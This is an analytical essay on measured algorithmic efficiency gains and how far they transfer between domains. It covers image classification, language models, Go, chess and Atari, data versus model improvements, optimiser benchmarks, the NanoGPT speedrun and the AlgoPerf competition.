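Estimates within vision suggest that the method matters at least as much as the domain. On ImageNet, OpenAI estimated a halving time of 16 months and Epoch AI estimated 9, a larger gap than the one between vision and language. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the difference partly to OpenAI's easy accuracy target, but their own figures barely support this. They estimate a halving time of 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's level, and 6.7 months at 80 percent. The roughly tenfold variation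 they report comes almost entirely from the hardest target, 88 percent. They also suggest that OpenAI's re-runs of old networks benefited from modern software libraries, which would hide some of the progress.

Compute also grew over time in both datasets, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the date. In a discussion of the vision results, Epoch AI said that models with unusual amounts of compute for their year would help. Few such models exist, partly because techniques designed for large models often do worse than older ones when scaled down. Growth in compute might also explain why the yearly gains in vision and language are similar, since Gundlach and colleagues find that most of the gain they measure in language depends on scale. If that were also true of vision, two fields that scaled up at similar speeds could show similar yearly gains even if they innovated at different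 rates.

The Transformer is a more concrete link between the domains, since 103 of the language models use it and the vision dataset includes image classifiers built on the same architecture. But it probably does not explain the similar rates. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer brought a 9.6-fold gain in language, out of an extrapolated total of about 22,000-fold for 2014 to 2023. Dividing it out leaves about 2,300-fold, which would lengthen the doubling time from 7.5 months to just under ten. In vision, the share of progress attributed to algorithms is largest between AlexNet and ResNeXt-101, neither of which is a Transformer. Ho and colleagues tried fitting only the other architectures, but the result was too noisy to use, with an interval that included negative doubling times.

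Neither study measures how much of the Transformer's gain in language carries over to images. Erdil and Besiroglu mention an experiment by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that shows why one cannot assume the gain is the same. A miniature vision Transformer performed poorly when given only as much compute as a digit-reading network from 1989.

Even equal rates would not show that the same improvements caused the gains in both domains. Vision researchers might have doubled efficiency every nine months with methods that work only on images, while language researchers did the same with methods that work only on text. One multiplier would then describe both domains, but a team building robots could use neither set of methods and might have made no progress. Extending the rate to a third domain requires a reason to think that domain shares the cause, such as methods that also work there or similar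 growth in research effort.

Evidence from other areas of computing gives little support for a universal rate. Erdil and Besiroglu cite work by Thorsten Koch and colleagues comparing software for two closely related kinds of optimisation problem. With hardware held fixed, the software became nine times as fast on one and about fifty times as fast on the other over about twenty years. They also cite a survey by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson in which around half of all families of algorithms had improved little or not at all. Vision and language, like the tasks that OpenAI picked, have attracted heavy investment, so they are a poor guide to neglected areas.

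### Little evidence from other domains

Repeating the measurement in many more domains would be a direct way to settle the question, but very little such work exists. There seems to be no estimate from 2025 or 2026 for speech, video, biology or robotics comparable to those for vision and language, and nothing has replaced the 2022 estimate for image classification. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) still draws on Erdil and Besiroglu for vision, alongside two studies of language models. Tadepalli notes that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

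Researchers do publish comparisons between a new method and a few older ones. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) reports that its image generator reached low error within 60 passes through the training data, whereas comparable systems needed 250 or 480. Passes can require different amounts of compute, so this is not yet a ratio of training compute. In biology, Martínez, Flechas Manrique and colleagues (2026), in *ProtModernBERT*, modernised the design of BERT, a language model, and trained it on protein sequences. They found that the newer components reduced training costs and, when compute was limited, mattered more than the number of parameters. This is better evidence that gains carry over between fields than a matching doubling time, because it tests language-model architecture on another kind of data. But a comparison at one moment cannot show how fast efficiency in protein modelling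 has improved.

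## Games: fast gains and different meanings of efficiency

Games have a longer record of measured progress than images or text, because programmers have rated chess programs against one another for decades. This record is hard to compare with the figures for vision and language, though, because "efficiency" in games has at least three meanings. It can mean the compute used in training, which effective compute is based on; the number of practice games or video frames a program learns from (sample efficiency); or the computation a finished program uses to choose its moves. Improving one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

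### Fifty times less training compute in Go

A much larger gain than the 8x in OpenAI's estimate followed in 2019, when Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* introduced KataGo, which learns by playing against itself, as AlphaZero does. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on about 27 graphics processors. This is 1.4 processor-years, about 50 times less than the roughly 74 used for ELF. Wu also estimated the arithmetic operations used to generate the practice games, from the number and size of the network evaluations, and again found a factor of about 50.

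To see where the gain came from, Wu trained versions of KataGo for about two days with one component missing and compared each with the full program. Four of the components looked general: varying the amount of search from move to move, exploring odd moves without learning to imitate them, a network layer that gathers information from the whole board, and practice at predicting the opponent's reply. The other two were specific to Go. One had the network predict the final score and the owner of each point on the board, and the other supplied it with hand-coded facts about the position. The savings were:

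General: 1.37 × 1.25 × 1.60 × 1.30 ≈ 3.6

Specific to Go: 1.65 × 1.55 ≈ 2.6

Together they give a factor of about 9.1, which leaves a factor of more than 5 unexplained. Wu suspects that the components contribute more than this, since several were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended, and attributes some of the remainder to differences in infrastructure and implementation. Still, a team building a program for another game would be unwise to plan on more than the 3.6x.

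Even the 3.6x was measured in Go, and calling it "general" is Wu's judgement. The factor of 1.60 for whole-board information is encouraging, because image classifiers already used a similar idea. But some Go tactics link distant parts of the board, so the idea may be worth more there than elsewhere. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) took several ideas from KataGo and cautions that their usefulness depends on the game. Go games are long, so a Go program may gain from finishing more of them, while a chess program may gain more from searching individual positions thoroughly.

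### Fewer frames, sometimes at the price of more compute

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) counted frames instead of FLOP. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for what its actions achieve. Dorner used published training curves to find how many frames each method needed to reach a fixed score, then fitted a trend to the best result at each date.

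On 57 Atari video games, sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the target score. In simulated movement tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, it doubled every 5 to 24 months when the program received exact positions from the simulator, and every 4 to 9 months when it worked from images. These rates are similar to those for image classifiers and language models, but they measure sample efficiency rather than compute efficiency.

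A method called Rainbow shows how far apart the two can be. Researchers retuned it to learn from very little play, mainly by updating the network more often for each frame, and cut the frames it needed by more than a factor of ten. One of the retuned versions used 32 times as much compute per frame. With exactly a tenfold cut in frames, total training compute would change by

32 / 10 = 3.2

So a tenfold gain in sample efficiency would be a threefold loss in training efficiency. Rainbow is an extreme case, though. Dorner notes that most improvements added far less compute, and that the networks behind most of the Atari progress stayed the same size, so some of the savings in frames probably saved compute too. Dorner did not measure how much compute they saved.

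Atari researchers have also used more data, not less. The most ambitious projects went from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion, because simulated frames are easy to generate, and Dorner attributes roughly half of the improvement in Atari scores to the extra frames. Physical robots can't collect data on that scale because their joints wear out.

Dorner's data end in 2020, and the trends could not have continued for long. The walking-task trend, for example, implied that a program would learn to walk from a single frame within six and a half years.

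### Old chess engines on new computers

A chess engine searches possible moves and judges the resulting positions, so a faster computer makes it stronger. Programmers measure its strength in Elo points. A player who leads by d points should score an average of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a win, so a 100-point lead means a score of about 64 percent.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that chess engines had gained around 50 rating points a year for four decades, and that Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades. Its estimates were very noisy, but they were consistent with hardware causing about half of the progress in both games. Rating lists make it hard to separate the effects of hardware and software. One Swedish list moved to faster computers at about the time it added Rybka 3, a much stronger engine,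 so both changes contributed to the jump in its top rating.

Later comparisons put old and new software on equal hardware, or estimated what each would do there.

| Comparison | Points from software | Points from hardware | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, versions 15 years apart | 360 | About 800 | About a third |
| PC engines of 1997 to Stockfish 8 on 2015 hardware | About 500 | About 400 | About half |
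| Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13, 2013 to 2021 | 190 or 442 | 189 | 50 to 70% |

The Crafty figures come from *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, which assumes a thousandfold increase in computer speed at 80 points per doubling. The figures for 1997 to 2015 come from *Efficiency and resource use scaling parity* by Erdil (2023), who sees a roughly even split between better methods and greater resources in several fields. The last row comes from *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* by Hippke (2021). It has two values because the gap between the Stockfish versions is 379 points on a list of many engines but 631 when Stockfish plays only against itself.

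Hippke also measured the Stockfish gain directly in compute. In games of 30 seconds or less, Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13 to play equally well. That is five doublings of efficiency in eight years, or one every 19 months. Good desktop processors became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish over the same period.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) points out that any such ratio depends on the level of play. Programmers design new engines for new computers, so part of the measured gain comes from adapting to more compute. Christiano proposed two matches to separate the effects. The first measures how little compute the new engine needs to beat the old engine running on the old computer. The second measures how much compute the old engine needs to beat the new engine running on the new computer.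 In Christiano's hypothetical example, the gain is 100x in the first match and 10,000x in the second.

Hippke's earlier experiment, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), fits this. Stockfish 8, running on a simulated 1994 home computer, matched the 1997 strength of Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Its advantage over older engines reached two to three orders of magnitude, but shrank on still slower machines, where no engine can do much. Hippke redid the analysis in 2021 with better speed data, which moved the computer's date from 1994 to 1997.

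### From a rating gain to a compute multiplier

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network called NNUE, which users could switch on to judge positions in place of the engine's hand-written rules. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the version using the network won 24,193 of 60,000 very short games against the old one, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. That is a score of 63.04 percent, so its lead was

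400 × log10(0.6304 / 0.3696) ≈ 93 points

If doubling the search adds r points, the old version would need 2^(93/r) times as much computation to match the new one.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) converts Stockfish's rating gains into multipliers with the formula e^(d/143), where d is the gain in points. This implies 99 points per doubling and gives NNUE a multiplier of 1.9. The constant matches speed tests reproduced in *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), where running 1 percent faster added 1.43 points in longer games. In games as short as those of the NNUE test, it added 2.10 points, which implies 146 points per doubling and a multiplier of 1.6. Both conversions apply a rule meant for speedups below about 5 percent to much larger ones.

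Over a wider range, r varies greatly. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke repeatedly halved the number of positions that Stockfish 8 could examine per move, starting from 17.5 million. The first four halvings lowered its rating by 14, 20, 28 and 35 points. The last one, from about 8,500 positions to 4,300, lowered it by 335.

| Where r comes from | Points per doubling | Multiplier for 93 points |
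|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8, about 4,300 to 8,500 positions per move | 335 | 1.2 |
| Speed tests in short games | 146 | 1.6 |
| Speed tests in longer games | 99 | 1.9 |
| Chess programmers' rule of thumb | 70 | 2.5 |
| Stockfish 8, about 1 to 17.5 million positions per move | 14 to 35 | About 15 |

The figure of 15 is rough, because Hippke played only 100 games for the first halving and another engine, Houdini 3, showed a different curve. But the range from 1.2 to 15 comes from the same rating gain.

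The dependence can also make a steady efficiency gain look as if it shrinks with thinking time. On the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish 12, the first release with NNUE, leads Stockfish 11 by 168 points in short games, 105 in longer ones and 90 in the longest. But if the index's short and longer games resemble those in the speed tests, the 168- and 105-point leads convert to nearly equal efficiency gains of 2.2x and 2.1x.

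The problem is worst for today's engines, because they play in the range where the curve may be flattest. Stockfish's developers report that version 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 Elo points on version 17. That is an efficiency gain of about 1.4x at 99 points per doubling, but more than 5x on the top part of Hippke's curve.

### Buying search with training

None of these multipliers includes the computation used to train NNUE. Experts wrote the old rules by hand, but the network learned from millions of positions that an engine had evaluated. The current training process can use more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish now needs less computation to play at a given strength partly because its developers, and Leela's, use much more of it beforehand.

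Training and search are therefore partly interchangeable. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search training can replace in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, then varied how much they searched during play. On the largest board, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search needed for the same strength by a factor of about fifteen, until the program was examining only one position.

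This makes it possible to convert training gains into search gains, at least in Hex. If a method cut the training compute needed tenfold, a developer could instead keep training compute unchanged and use about 15 times less compute for search. A developer who trains one program and lets it play millions of games might well prefer that. However, the rate applies to one family of methods in one game, and Jones did not measure a corresponding rate for practice games.

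Ratings were also easier to convert into training compute in Hex than in chess. Between random and perfect play, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points on every board size, so a 93-point lead always corresponded to about 1.5x as much compute. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar scaling in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago.

### What carried over between games

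AlphaZero, the best-known case of portability in games, used the same learning method to reach top strength in chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, with a separately trained network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, describes it as the first demonstration that a game program could be both general and strong. The results show that the method works in all three games, but not that the efficiency gain was equal in each. Calculating a common multiplier would require a reference method for every game and the compute each needed to reach the same strength. The strongest earlier chess engines relied on hand-written knowledge, so they have no comparable figure for training compute. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second during play and Stockfish 70 million, but each of AlphaZero's evaluations took far more arithmetic.

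Parts of AlphaZero also suited some games better than others. Its network used convolutions to find local patterns. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) argues that this suits Go better than chess, where a bishop can act across the whole board, and uses a Transformer instead. The benefit depended heavily on how the network represented positions on the board, so the language architecture had to be adapted to chess. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Leela with a Transformer won several elite tournaments in which Stockfish also played.

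NNUE came to chess from a closer field, shogi. The Chessprogramming wiki credits it to Yu Nasu, who introduced it for shogi in 2018. Shogi programmers were already combining it with a search based on Stockfish's, so it fitted the chess developers' engine. They could reuse the design but had to train new networks on chess positions. The result was still worth about 90 points in chess. Calculating what share of the gain carried over would also require the gain in shogi, converted to compute at a comparable level of play.

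NNUE is fast in both games because a typical move changes only a few squares. The engine can update part of the network's calculation and reuse the rest, so the network needs little enough computation to run on an ordinary processor.

### Exact rules, cheap practice and a clear winner

Much of the progress in games depends on conditions that are absent when a language model learns to predict text. Search works because the rules determine exactly which position follows each move. Self-play works because a computer can easily generate millions of games and the rules determine the winner of each. KataGo varies how much it searches to balance playing more games against analysing each move more carefully, a choice that does not arise when the training text already exists. KataGo also uses hand-coded Go features, which are useless for text.

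Other ideas could apply more widely. Wu suggests that whenever a result is made up of smaller ones, as a Go score is made up of individual points, training a network to predict the parts should help it learn the whole. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming problems, where a computer can check the answer, also trains language models under conditions closer to those of a game.

Some people doubt that chess is informative about AI. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that a problem has decades of smooth records only if nobody solved it quickly, and that chess engines had improved through an accumulation of narrow tricks. Another argued that the strength of the best game programs now depends mostly on training neural networks, which cannot be compared directly with older techniques. Christiano replied to the second that the question was how much progress a given increase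 in research effort produces. If doubling the effort had doubled performance in a few different fields, that would be some evidence about neural networks too, even though the improvements are different. Testing this requires data on research effort as well as on results, and Grace had found the effort much harder to measure.

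## What the gains in language models consist of

Ho and colleagues' results imply that language models had become about 22,000 times as efficient by 2023, but they don't show which improvements were responsible. This matters for any claim about AI in general, because a new network design might also help with images or games, while a cleaner collection of web pages would not. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the total by experiment, first testing components one at a time and then training old and new designs at a range of sizes.

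### Many small improvements

The component tests used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers retuned the learning rate each time they put back an older component, then measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Modern component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87x |
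| AdamW, the standard optimiser | Plain gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17x |
| Cosine schedule for the learning rate | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05x |

No single change to the transformer doubled efficiency. Putting back four older components at once produced a "Retro Transformer" close to the original 2017 design. The gains measured separately for the four modern replacements multiply to 3.55x, but the modern transformer was only 1.3x as efficient as the Retro one. Most of the 7.9x gain over an LSTM therefore came from switching to the transformer architecture.

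Gundlach and colleagues used published estimates for improvements that are hard to test at this size: up to 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, 1.7x for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and up to 3x for choosing better data. Even with these included, they could account for less than 100x at small scale, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

### Two changes that grow with compute

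The explanation they propose is that some gains were much larger in the big training runs of later years. To test this, they trained LSTMs, Retro Transformers and modern Transformers at sizes from 1.6 million to about 29 million parameters. Removable loss fell with compute, C, as

Modern Transformer: C^(−0.093)

Retro Transformer: C^(−0.089)

LSTM: C^(−0.067)

A tenfold increase in compute cut removable loss by about 19 percent for either Transformer but only 14 percent for the LSTM. To match a modern Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4x for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

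Gundlach and colleagues revised their figures after first publishing them in 2025. The first version is the one that Epoch AI and Forethought discuss.

| Training compute | Gain over an LSTM, first version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| About 10^15 FLOP | 6.3x | 7.9x |
| About 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 26x | 29x |
| Typical of 2017 | 91x | 77x |
| Typical of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP | 6,930x | 3,360x |
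| About 10^23 FLOP | Over 20,000x | No figure |

Only the first two rows come from the range the researchers tested. The last two also include other improvements, among them the twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models.

The second scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that most of any increase go into size, so that 100 times the compute would mean about 29 times the parameters but only 3.5 times the text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly a factor of ten each. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute wasted by following the older advice. It gives a gain of 1.1x at 10^18 FLOP, 1.2x at 10^20, 3.7x at the 2023 level and about 7x at 10^23. The mistake wasted little compute until training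 runs became very large, which may be why it went unnoticed for two years. The formula assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice, and for many models nobody outside the laboratory knows whether they did.

In the revised reconstruction, the move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes 352x and the rebalancing 3.7x. Everything else contributes about 2.6x:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, and the first two factors make up 88 percent of the logarithm of the total. The true share could be higher, because Forethought cites studies in which the mixture-of-experts gain also grows with compute. One study estimates this gain at 7x for 10^22 FLOP, and another at 20x for only 10^20 FLOP. The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000x by a factor of about 6.5.

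### One domain, several multipliers

These results are a problem for effective compute even within language models. If a developer trains a modern model with 10^23 FLOP, the gain measured at 10^15 FLOP puts its effective compute relative to an LSTM at 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The gain extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP puts it at 2 × 10^27, more than 3,000 times as much. Both calculations concern text and use the same reference method, so resolving how gains transfer between domains would not remove the discrepancy.

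In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suspects that Ho and colleagues' estimate counts growth in compute as algorithmic progress. The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute, and he thinks the estimate attributes that growth to later years. One commenter doubted this because the method uses many models from after 2018, and it should find no progress if later ones did no better than earlier ones with the same compute. The commenter conceded that date and compute rise together so closely in the data that the results are very noisy.

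The measured gain depends as much on the reference method as on the scale. In the revised figures, the best methods of 2023 are 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM at that year's compute, about 9.5 times as efficient as a Retro Transformer trained on Kaplan's advice, and 2.6 times as efficient as the same Transformer with the right balance of size and data. Forethought compares scales using the first version of the figures, in which the gain is 21,400x if compute grows as it did historically but 155x if it stays at 10^18 FLOP. Holding compute fixed roughly halves the pace of progress, and nearly all of the 155x comes from the single change from LSTMs to Transformers.

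There is no reason to expect a gain in the thousands in a field that adopts the Transformer but trains with only 10^16 FLOP. The largest part of the language gain also depends on having started from LSTMs. Image classification started from convolutional networks such as AlexNet, so its gain from adopting Transformers could be very different. Speech is a closer match to language, as Gundlach and colleagues cite work by Droppo and Elibol in which Transformers also scaled better than LSTMs at modelling the sounds of speech.

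Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the pattern may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Developers who expected compute to keep growing had reason to seek methods that work well in large runs. If compute stopped growing, they might find more ways to improve small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

### How far the extrapolation reaches

The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the largest figures come from extending the fitted lines by five orders of magnitude or more. In the review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls this extrapolation heroic and notes that the scale dependence could change with scale.

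Small errors in the slopes change the total a lot over that distance. The exponents for the modern Transformer and the LSTM differ by 0.026. When Gundlach and colleagues made this difference 25 percent smaller or larger, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total for 2023 ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in both cases, so that conclusion is more reliable than the total.

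The lines fit the measured points closely, and the more serious doubt is whether the LSTMs were as good as they could be. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. In one test, turning off dropout, a common precaution against memorising the training data, lowered an LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. More such discoveries could narrow the gap or change how it varies with scale. Some earlier studies also found that a network's design has little effect on how steeply its loss falls. However, the experiments could also understate the gap, because models with a few million parameters are unlikely to reveal improvements that only work in large ones.

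### Better text or better models

Gundlach and colleagues used the same training text throughout, so their experiments did not measure any gain from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) varied the text and the model separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public dataset and a published recipe, meaning an architecture, optimiser and training settings. They then trained models using combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 FLOP.

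The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the newest was that of OLMo 2, an open model. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, Ultra-FineWeb, consists of pages from scrapes of the whole web, selected by a classifier trained to predict which pages will improve a model. Patel and Han compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because loss would not have been a fair measure for models trained on such different text.

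At 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a 12.0x gain and newer recipes gave 3.7x. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding a fixed contribution for each dataset to one for each recipe explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44x over six years, and data accounts for about two-thirds of that on a log scale. The small contribution from recipes agrees with the ablation experiments, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the comparison leaves out the largest architectural change.

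Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Much of it made larger runs possible by stabilizing training or reducing its memory use, and a comparison at fixed compute does not measure that benefit. They also expect the data gain to shrink in larger models. Small models benefit from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity, while large ones can also learn something useful from poor text. Their experiments did not cover AI-generated (synthetic) data, which laboratories now use widely.

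Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found direct evidence of such shrinkage. They trained models on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large archive of the web, with and without five standard filters. A model with 15 million parameters did better with most of the filters than without them, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered text, though only after many passes over it. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens in their version of the archive, unfiltered, could become the best choice at around 10^30 FLOP. That is about 10,000 times the 10^26 FLOP that Forethought gives for current training runs, so filtering may stay worthwhile for some time.

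The split between data and models affects how much of the gain carries over to other fields, because image classifiers and Go programs do not learn from web text. If every change to the recipe carried over to images in full, the gain there would be 3.7x. Applying the whole 44x would overstate it by a factor of 12, unless image researchers had improved their own data by as much. The general idea of training a classifier to select good examples may well transfer, but each field has to assemble its own data, and its gain depends on how bad those data were to begin with. AlphaZero did not need such a filter because it generated its own games.

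### Millidge's case for data

A year before that experiment, the AI researcher Beren Millidge had proposed a very similar one and predicted that the datasets would matter more. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge points out that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to training data that are more plentiful and much closer to benchmark tasks. Laboratories pay experts to write questions and worked answers, and two of the companies that supply such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

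Part of the gain may not extend to all text. Millidge suggests that Llama 2 is probably better than Qwen3 at answering questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 and the history of internet spam. Few people want those abilities, but if this is right, a single multiplier for language would imply that they had improved when they had declined.

Millidge describes the evidence as "theoretically just vibes". Some of Qwen3's lead over Llama 2 comes from scale, because Qwen3 learned from more text, which takes more compute. Another difficulty, which Ho raises in the Epoch AI review, is that some estimates try to exclude synthetic data and models that learn from other models, yet still find very fast progress. A commenter on Byrnes's post questioned the division between data and algorithms. AlphaGo Zero learned from games that its own algorithm produced, and practice problems for reinforcement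 learning are useless until someone invents a way to learn from them. In such cases, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from data and how much from algorithms.

### Byrnes's case for few large gains

Byrnes accepts that better data matter, but estimates that improvements in learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer itself and the correction to Kaplan's advice, have brought less than a 10x gain in efficiency since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. Byrnes counts other advances separately, including handling longer texts, running efficiently on particular chips, and the training that turned text predictors into assistants. Gains from running efficiently on chips are limited because no program can use more than 100 percent of a chip's capacity.

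Gains in that category can also be counted twice. In an example from Byrnes, a laboratory uses 60 percent of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and usage drops to 40 percent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then get usage back to 60 percent and might report a 1.5x algorithmic gain. But if the laboratory's compute figure already assumes 60 percent usage, multiplying that figure by 1.5 counts the improvement twice.

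As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. The ratio is about 600, which Byrnes splits as follows:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (chip efficiency) × 8 (data) = 600

This shows that the view is compatible with a large fall in cost. It doesn't test the view, because Byrnes chose the last three factors to fit.

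In the most detailed reply to the post, a commenter argues that public models contradict it. The leading Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use more than a dozen techniques that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, including a much finer division of the network into experts and a new optimiser that by itself improves efficiency about 2x. The commenter also compared three older model families that did not learn from other models. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, from 2023, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, with about a tenth of the compute.

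Byrnes answered that Gopher was trained on about 20 times as much book text, so the example might equally show the value of data. The example is also odd evidence for progress over time, since the oldest of the three models is the most efficient. The list of untested techniques is a stronger objection. One of the Gundlach paper's co-authors replied that the paper covers only the period up to mid-2023, which excludes many of those techniques. After the discussion, Byrnes raised the estimate from 3–5x to 10x.

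### Do gains from optimisers last?

Researchers have tested optimisers at several model sizes, so these tests can help show whether gains found in small models persist in larger ones. An optimiser adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors. AdamW calculates the adjustment for each parameter separately, while newer optimisers such as Muon and SOAP treat a layer's weights together as a matrix.

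In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives after carefully tuning each one. The matrix-based optimisers were 1.4x as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1x as fast at 1.2 billion. Many of their inventors had claimed they were twice as fast. Wen and colleagues found that a better learning rate alone could make a widely used AdamW baseline up to twice as fast, so some of the claimed speedups came mostly from comparison with a badly tuned baseline.

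*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found that SOAP's lead was smaller in a model with 720 million parameters than in smaller ones, though two other alternatives beat AdamW by a wide margin at that size. But in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a steady gain of about 1.4x in models ranging from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used a fixed rule to adjust the learning rate and other settings to the size of the model, and the gain quickly disappeared when they used the wrong rule. A gain that seems to depend on scale can therefore be the result of poor tuning. Estimates of the gain are also sensitive to small errors in loss, because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2 percent difference in loss can correspond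 to a 40 percent difference in compute, which is as large as the gain they reported.

Both comparisons used models much smaller than the largest ones. Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, was an early large model to use a version of Muon. Its success shows that the optimiser works at that size, but not how much compute it saved.

Muon came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a fixed loss on fixed data as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time on eight H100 chips from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Nearly all of this 31x speedup came from doing fewer operations, so it roughly matches the reduction in training compute.

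A 31x gain in 22 months is a doubling time of about four and a half months, but the contest started from a design that was already out of date. Measured from GPT-2's release in 2019, the gain is about 1.6x a year. Contributors got 6.7x from techniques they took directly from existing papers and software, 3.0x from existing techniques they adapted, and only 1.6x from inventions.

Even so, a 31x gain with no improvement in data is more than the 10x that Byrnes allows. Some of the difference probably comes from tricks that suit one small model, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the techniques are unlikely to scale. Most seem to still work in moderately larger models, since the methods brought only slightly smaller gains in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

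## AlgoPerf: one training method timed on several domains

Tests on language models can show that an optimiser such as Muon saves compute in training them, but not whether it would save as much in speech recognition or medical imaging. AlgoPerf, a competition run by the engineering consortium MLCommons, comes closest to testing this directly. Entrants submit one training method, and the organisers measure how long it takes to reach a fixed score on tasks from several domains.

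### Fixed models, fixed hardware and fixed targets

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) sets out the design. The first version had eight tasks, or workloads. Two were classifying ImageNet photographs with different networks, and two were recognising speech. The others were translating German into English, reconstructing MRI scans, predicting the properties of molecules from their structure, and predicting whether people will click on an advertisement.

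The organisers supply the data, the networks and the computer, which had eight graphics processors in the first round. Entrants choose how to update the network's parameters at each step and how to select and group the training examples. They may not alter the network or add data.

To set each target, Dahl and colleagues tried four standard optimisers with 200 combinations of settings each, allowing three-quarters of the time that entrants would later get. They then repeated the best run 20 times and took the median result.

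AlgoPerf measures training time on a fixed machine, not FLOP. When an optimiser's steps need more arithmetic, the measured time usually reflects this, but it can also understate the extra arithmetic. In the 2023 tests, preparing the data took longer than the training arithmetic on the advertising, MRI and molecule workloads. An optimiser could do extra calculations while the processors waited for data, without taking longer overall, so a speed-up on these workloads may not mean an equal saving in training compute.

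Optimisers also have settings, such as the learning rate, that developers usually adjust for each task. With unlimited adjustment, an optimiser that needs different settings for each task could still appear portable. When Dahl and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each of four optimisers, every combination did at least 16.9 percent worse on at least one workload than the best combination for that workload.

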